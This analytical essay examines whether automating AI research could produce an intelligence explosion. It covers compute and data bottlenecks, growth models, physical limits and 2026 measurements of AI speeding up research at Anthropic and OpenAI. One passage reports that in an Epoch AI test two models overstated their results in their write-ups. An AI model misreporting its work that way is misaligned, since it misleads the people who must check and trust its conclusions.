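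The measured speed of progress therefore depends on the comparison. Suppose a company trains a series of modern transformers, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of a simpler transformer trained at the same scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips might see much less progress than the historical trend suggests. It might also miss the best new algorithms, because they could look unremarkable in small tests.

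Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency (A). If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect without more compute.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much they would find. Ho suspects such discoveries are hard, since researchers would otherwise have made more of them already.

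In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, from the 1.4 used by Chan and colleagues to 0.7, and Davidson accepts that this could "very plausibly" prevent a software-driven explosion.

But scale can't explain all recent progress. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

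### How much "software progress" is better data?

Better data may contribute more to gains in algorithmic efficiency than better algorithms do. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few purely algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact in recent years. He considers reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers the most important change, and this depends on good sets of tasks. Developers have also moved from barely sorted web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by models for a particular purpose.

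Training data from a larger model can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a smaller one, if the compute that went into the larger model isn't counted. This technique is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation could help a company run more AI researchers, but on its own it doesn't push capabilities beyond those of the larger model.

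The evidence that data explains most of the progress is suggestive at best. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, but the best new one was about ten times better. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Ho thinks data and scale both matter, but isn't convinced that together they account for all the progress.

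If most gains do come from data, that could either slow the loop or speed it up. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, warns that pretraining's main source of progress could stall because developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so many times. How far synthetic data can extend the collection remains uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also expect filtering to give a one-time boost, but they think AI could keep producing better exercises for reinforcement learning. In that case, better data might let a company avoid some of the compute bottleneck.

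### Could the loop run out of data?

Davidson divides the data problem into quantity, quality and coverage. He isn't worried about quantity during a software-driven explosion, because better training methods need less data to reach the same performance, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments.

Data quality is a bigger concern. Developers now improve their data partly by copying human skill. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it will have nobody to copy. It could still make better examples by thinking about problems for a long time, then train on them, but this would use scarce compute. Davidson expects this approach to work because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve the problem.

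When AI invents something new, there is little training data about it. Today's models understand transformers well because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them. If AI invented a replacement, no comparable material would exist. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, since current models need far more examples than people do to learn a new idea. AI might therefore fall behind human researchers in using the methods it discovered, even if it matched them on older ones. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could address it by generating large amounts of practice material or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer examples.

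Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

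The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying constant. If good training data became steadily harder to produce as models improved, the handicap would grow with each step. That would lower r, just as it would if ideas became harder to find more quickly. Davidson gives reasons for expecting a constant handicap, but there is no data yet from models that are better than people at AI research.

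### Tasks that only people can do

Some parts of research, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing, may resist automation for much longer than others. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the slowest can set the pace for everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but tasks that improve slowly still hold back growth.

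The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. If people do 10% of the work, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, and if they do 1%, it can't exceed a hundredfold. If a company's AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, this limit would double every year. The last few tasks could hold the loop back for a long time or only briefly, depending on how quickly AI takes them over.

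Genewein and colleagues point out that any task that still needed people would become an economic bottleneck, increasing the pressure to automate it. That pressure may not be enough if nobody can define success at the task well enough to train a model on it.

### Narrow progress and temporary spurts

Even if nothing stops AI from accelerating AI research, its other abilities might not keep up, because the improvement loop needs only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter for the wider economy.

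Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that efficiency grows about 1.6 times as fast after a tenfold gain. If the same tenfold gain halves the benefit that broad capabilities get from each further 1% of efficiency, they grow at about 0.8 times their original rate. Research algorithms would improve faster and faster while progress in the rest of the economy slowed.

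This could happen if AI kept getting better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, but lacked good data for other kinds of work. Some recent achievements fit this pattern. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. These are all much easier to check than a business strategy or a new theory of disease. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

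Narrow progress could still spread. An AI system might discover a way of learning that needs very little data, and other systems could then use it to learn ordinary jobs. Davidson thinks this is likely because learning algorithms often work well on new tasks even when trained networks don't. AlphaZero's learning algorithm, for example, mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess can't play Go. He calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. But companies might refuse to share such recordings, and an algorithm that worked well on digital tasks might do worse in a hospital or on a building site.

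Acceleration could also stop early if AI improved only some parts of its own development. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the unimproved process accounts for most of the compute.

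Some processes also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where tests take few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs.

An experiment by METR gives some support to this picture. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had almost levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers' returns on spending fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how newer systems would do, but they show that a large early speed-up can be a poor guide to later progress.

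### Adding chips and economic growth to the loop

The argument that compute will hold the loop back depends on the stock of chips staying fixed. Over a longer period, AI could help design better chips and build more of them, and companies could pay for both with their growing revenue. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives better chip technology about 65% and greater chip production about 80%.

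Feedback loops that would each slow down on their own can also speed up when combined. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises monthly software progress by 0.7% and monthly hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises monthly hardware progress by 0.7% and monthly software progress by 0.4%. If only software improves, its monthly progress rises by a smaller percentage than its level does, so its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, monthly progress in each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates increase.

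*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general model in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. In practice, this means that growth becomes very fast before something outside the model stops it.

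This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's more cautious conclusion comes from a model in which slow-improving tasks continue to limit growth. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will learn to do the hardest tasks, which neither model can settle.

The wider loops are also slower than the software loop. AI companies already use better models to attract money for more chips, although much of that money comes from investors rather than customers. Making and running the chips takes factories, power and data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If software progress slows for lack of compute, it can pick up again, but only as people or machines build more chips.

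## How fast and how far could the growth go?

### Rounds that keep getting shorter

Some of the earliest models of an intelligence explosion were about faster chips. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once AI systems did the research that makes computing cheaper. Ord describes a simplified version, similar to Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own chips. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so computers become infinitely fast by the end of that time. Ord calls growth that reaches infinity at a finite date "singular growth".

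Solomonoff's own model was more gradual because it included the cost of building the AI workforce. He assumed that human computer scientists halved the cost of computing every four years, and that a workforce twice as large would halve it every two years. He also assumed that people would spend a fixed amount each year on new AI researchers. If a year's spending initially bought a tenth of the human community's capacity, the workforce in his equations became infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortened this to about five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthened it to about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but he thought it very likely that the workforce could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

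The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the least feedback that would produce a singularity. In Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the speed of growth is x^p, where x is the current level. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 1 when p is 2, 10 when p is 1.1, and 100 when p is 1.01. In Jones's equation, p is above 1 whenever r is above 1, so any r above 1 produces a singularity.

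But Moravec also found a formula between the two. If x grows at a rate of x(1 + log x), it eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of formula because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### What changes when growth comes in steps

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but each round of a real loop takes time. Ord compares this loop to the howl that builds when a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and in AI it may be months or years.

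Suppose each round takes three months and capability, A, grows according to this rule:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

| Time | A |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 |
| 9 months | 42 |
| 1 year | 1,806 |
| 15 months | 3,263,442 |
| 2 years | about 10^52 |

A grows explosively but stays finite at every date, because each round adds a finite amount and there are only four rounds a year. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after three months.

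Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

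The first condition is stricter than it may seem, because rounds can shrink towards zero and still add up to an unlimited amount of time. If the first round takes three months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, then a hundred rounds take about 16 months and a thousand take about 22. If the second round instead takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth as long, and so on, even infinitely many rounds fit into about five months.

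Each condition has to hold separately, and a huge success on one can't make up for a failure on the other. The following cases all start with A = 1:

| Length of each round | Amount added in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | A² | Finite at every date |
| 3 months, then 1.5, 1, 0.75 … | A² | Finite at every date |
| 3 months, then half as long each time | 1 | Infinite after 6 months |
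| 3 months, then half as long each time | 1, then half as much each time | Never passes 3 |

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they have any minimum, however short, growth can't reach a singularity. It can still be faster than exponential, because that requires only that each round multiply capability by a larger factor than the last. He therefore considers the default case to be growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, a kind that doesn't exist in the simplest continuous models.

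The result corrects the mathematics, but it isn't very reassuring. Physical limits would rule out a capability of 10^52 after two years, just as they would rule out an infinite one. Generation time matters more in practice if the gain per round stays modest. If every round doubles capability, year-long rounds double it each year, while month-long rounds multiply it by 4,096 each year. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth stops accelerating. Ord adds that RSI could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, since a decade of progress would then take a year.

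The theorem also implies that a singularity is hard to predict from data. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but even if the pattern continued forever, capability would still be finite at any date. An r above 1, measured over a few years, is evidence that progress may accelerate for a while, but it can't establish for how long.

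### Infinite on one scale, ordinary on another

Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in every 1,000, and finally none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but the success rate rises only from 99% to 100%.

Ord observes that if METR's measure, the length of task an AI system can complete, became infinite, the system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new experience. Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure, because even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work that nobody can score reliably.

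Other changes of scale matter less here than they did for Chalmers's argument. For example, if a quantity reaches infinity at a certain date, its logarithm reaches infinity at the same date.

### How long does one round take?

Each round of improvement takes much longer in some loops than in others. An agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

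Long training runs are an obvious limit on how fast language models can improve, and runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains why this can't continue indefinitely. A developer who starts early can train for longer, but one who waits can use better chips and algorithms. At recent rates of progress, runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile, and Epoch AI expected leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Faster progress would lower that maximum, since a long run would be out of date sooner.

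In March 2025, Tom Davidson estimated that a typical training run took about three months, while leading models came out one to two years apart. Much of the remaining time went into research, including the experiments that come before a full run. If AI cut all the remaining time to almost nothing but training still took three months, new generations would arrive four to eight times as often. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the training itself.

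Developers could shorten training by giving up some capability. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time if the work divides well enough among the chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes Davidson's estimate of the resulting delay. He assumes that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

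That result assumes developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation came suddenly, while runs still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. Davidson modelled this case with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Capability eventually reaches infinity in his model, which stands for some unknown limit in reality. The table gives the time from full automation to that point.

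| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter, or developers can make large gains without retraining, for example by running a finished model more efficiently. His model reaches infinity only because he assumes retraining is continuous. Ord's theorem rules out reaching infinity when training runs are separate and have a minimum length, so the model is least realistic in the last months before that point.

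Manufacturing makes the hardware loops even slower, but this matters less for a software-driven explosion than for any growth that continues after software improvements run out.

### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, combines an initial jump in research speed, Jones's equation and a limit on how good software can get in one simulation. The simulation starts when AI takes over all research at one company, and the stock of chips stays fixed. For each human researcher, the company gets 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold.

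Their first parameter is how much faster software progress becomes at that moment. Five AI researchers estimated the effect on overall AI progress, and their average answer was 5×. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so they convert this to 10× for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the result was 28×. A simple economic model gives 15×, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8×, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

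The second parameter is r, the returns to research effort. Here it covers only the returns to extra labour, since experimental compute stays fixed. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in five steps:

1. Better training makes models smarter as well as cheaper to run, which doubles r to 2.8.
2. Improvements after pretraining raise it to about 4.
3. A fixed supply of compute for experiments lowers it to about 3.
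4. Researchers can no longer look for easy improvements at ever-larger scales, which lowers it to about 1.7.
5. Software will have moved closer to its limits by the time AI takes over, which leaves about 1.2.

Most of these steps are judgements, and the final value is only slightly above the threshold for acceleration. If smarter models added nothing to research beyond what cheaper ones do, the same steps would give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

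The third parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they estimate by comparing AI with the brain. A person's learning over a lifetime takes roughly 10^24 calculations. If training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28, it learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. However, they allow for a gap between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

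Human learning is probably far from the limit too. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, but if it receives one piece of data a second, it gets only about a billion in 30 years. By the rules developers use for language models, that is far too little data for a network of its size. People also spend much of their time learning things unrelated to their work, often from poor explanations. Davidson and Houlden multiply rough guesses for these and other shortcomings and conclude that software could become 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as human learning.

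| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |

The limits are 6 to 16 years of AI progress away at the recent rate, which is about a tenfold rise in effective compute a year. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, measured in doublings, and progress then begins to slow.

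Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They defined a year of AI progress as the combined gains from software and compute at recent rates, so fitting three years of AI progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
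| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, and another three separated GPT-3.5 from OpenAI's o3. Ten years of progress in one year would more than meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, so a rapid but less extreme acceleration is more likely in this model.

The one-year results depend heavily on the guesses about the initial speed-up. If every simulated company kept its initial speed-up for a year, with no feedback from better AI to faster research, the chance of three years of progress would be about 60% and the chance of ten years would be about 17%, almost the same as the published results. Feedback matters more for sudden bursts. Ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as usual, which is more than the highest initial speed-up in the model. It still happened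 in 12% of the simulations.

Adding the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% if AI takes over research gradually, although Davidson and Houlden also assumed higher returns and more distant limits in that version. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require extremely large efficiency gains or a new paradigm. Their main model can't produce it because it puts the limits at most 16 years of progress away.

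They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They set ρ to 0 in the formula for compute bottlenecks, so a lack of chips slows research but never limits how fast it can go. This assumption is particularly favourable to an explosion, since 0 is the most optimistic value in the range Davidson considers likely. On the other hand, they leave out all growth in the stock of chips, which would add to progress during the same year.

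### Where would the growth stop?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room for improvement in software, chip technology and chip production. Its software estimate, about 10^12, relies on the same comparison with the brain.

The energy needed to erase information sets one physical limit on chip efficiency. According to Landauer's principle, a computer can't erase more than about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule. If each calculation erases about ten bits, the maximum is 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13, which leaves room for roughly a three-million-fold improvement. Current chip technology could probably become only about 200 times more efficient. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit, but nobody knows whether this would be practical.

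Energy also limits the number of chips. AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate, and its share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses. Together, these increases could give AI roughly 10^5 times as much energy. Capturing all the energy from the Sun would multiply that by another billion.

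| What improves | Possible rise in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | about 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | about 10^18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | about 10^23 |
| All three, using all the Sun's energy | about 10^32 |

The physical limits are therefore too distant to prevent an intelligence explosion. In the earlier calculations based on Jones's equation, progress became ten times as fast after software improved 370-fold or, with a more realistic λ, a millionfold, both far below 10^12. But the software estimate is much less certain than the energy estimates, because it multiplies several guesses about how badly people learn. The largest well-measured gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about a hundredfold, over three years.

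Growth could also stop long before it reached these limits. Ord points out that the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible algorithm, just as the best silicon chip might fall short of what physics allows. An AI system might lack data about skills that people rarely put into words, or start with a weakness that it can't overcome. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. An intelligence explosion therefore might not end close to perfect intelligence, and different explosions might end at different levels.

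Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Progress is roughly exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, improvements run out and capability levels off, so the curve looks like a stretched S.

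The simplest S-shaped curve comes from adding a ceiling, K, to the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

If A starts at 1 and the ceiling is 1,000, the growth rate has fallen by only 1% when A reaches 10, by 10% when it reaches 100, and by half when it reaches 500. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ several-fold, so researchers could not detect a slowdown of even 10%. Capability could rise a hundredfold along this curve without researchers being able to tell that only a tenfold gain remained.

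## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies can measure how much of the work AI does, ask their staff how much more they get done with it, or track how fast their models improve. The speed of improvement is the most direct measure of acceleration, but it can also rise for other reasons, such as larger training runs. The first two measures are more closely tied to AI's contribution, but a company could produce far more code without getting better models any sooner.

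### How much of the work does AI do?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

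Some of that code did jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have given anyone the job, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

Claude has also become more reliable. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions succeed without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. A Claude model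 may rate Claude's work too generously, and Anthropic warns that the success rates also change when staff ask Claude to do different things.

A later figure from Anthropic, which Chan and colleagues cite, is more relevant to full automation. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a very fast rise, but automating 26% of the work wouldn't by itself speed up research much. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speedup would also require AI to help people with the other 74%.

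OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models.

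Success on short tasks doesn't carry over easily to whole projects. Suppose a project consists of five tasks, and the agents' chance of success on each is independent of the others. With a success rate of 23% per task, agents would finish about 0.06% of such projects without help. Doubling the rate to 46% would raise that share 32-fold, to about 2%, but people would still have to step in on nearly every project.

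More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and watched training runs, and did little high-level planning. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex, its coding agent, and reached a record in August. But the company's compute had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents.

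The amount of compute a company uses to run agents is also informative, because it could use the same chips for experiments. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. The company said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the compute, but it hasn't said how large the share was to begin with.

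### Can AI decide what to try next?

Anthropic has tried to measure how quickly its models are closing the remaining gap with people in judgement. Its researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in early 2026 when a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed each model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person suggested the better step.

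Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers' choices had gone badly, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence, since every model faced the same moments.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

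This comparison is biased in the opposite direction from Anthropic's, because the human method had already succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a new method presumably fall well short of the best ones. The result is still strong evidence that current models can't replace good researchers at finding new methods. The overstated write-ups also matter, because a company that let agents run its research would have to check their conclusions, which would take up some of the time they save.

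Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the pattern in the company data, where AI carries out research much better than it directs it.

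Models are weak at debugging as well as judgement. Cunningham and colleagues note that in AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Anthropic argues that research can speed up a great deal even if AI never learns good judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If AI does that work, each researcher can direct far more of it. A large one-time gain from this is plausible. But for research to keep accelerating, each person would have to direct more and more work, or AI would have to take over the directing too.

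### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. One reason is that researchers also read, plan, interpret results and talk to colleagues, and more code doesn't directly increase how much of this they get done.

A standard economic model gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only the coding, and they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. The result might seem to depend on σ, which here describes how easily extra code can replace other work. But once the eightfold rise in code is known, σ hardly matters:

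| How easily code replaces other work | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily (σ = 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then have required AI to speed up coding enormously, which would also have freed a lot of time for other work. When code is a good replacement, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up can explain the eightfold increase. Research output rises nearly threefold in both cases.

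The model rules out the extreme case in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers couldn't use more than twice as much code as before, even if coding took no time, so most of the extra code from an eightfold rise would be useless.

Some of the eightfold increase in code probably isn't useful. AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same task, and people ask for tools and tests they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. If AI's code were one and a half times as long as it needed to be, and half of what remained had almost no value, the useful increase would be 2.7-fold. With σ at 1, research output would then rise only about 1.6-fold. Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more enjoyable rather than because it produces the most research. However, the model leaves out any help that AI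 gives with tasks other than coding.

Staff surveys give higher estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. METR reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, about Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. It said the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had older tools and less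 practice with them, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps in 2026, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because progress depends on compute too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd preferred this estimate in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), and calculated that it would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

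| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8× |
| Output per researcher, according to staff | about 4× |
| Output per researcher, from the model, if all code is equally useful | about 2.8× |
| Output per researcher, according to Greenblatt | about 1.6× |
| Overall pace of AI progress, according to Todd | about 1.2× |

The numbers cover slightly different dates in the first half of 2026, but that doesn't explain most of the spread. The overall pace of research is what matters, but it is much harder to measure from outside than lines of code, which are easy to count but the least informative about progress.

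### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

Todd saw a possible acceleration in the models themselves. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. But it was a single model and, judging by its price, about five times larger than its predecessor. Todd thought the jump was probably either a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

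An outsider would need internal data to test that explanation, and METR obtained some later in the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

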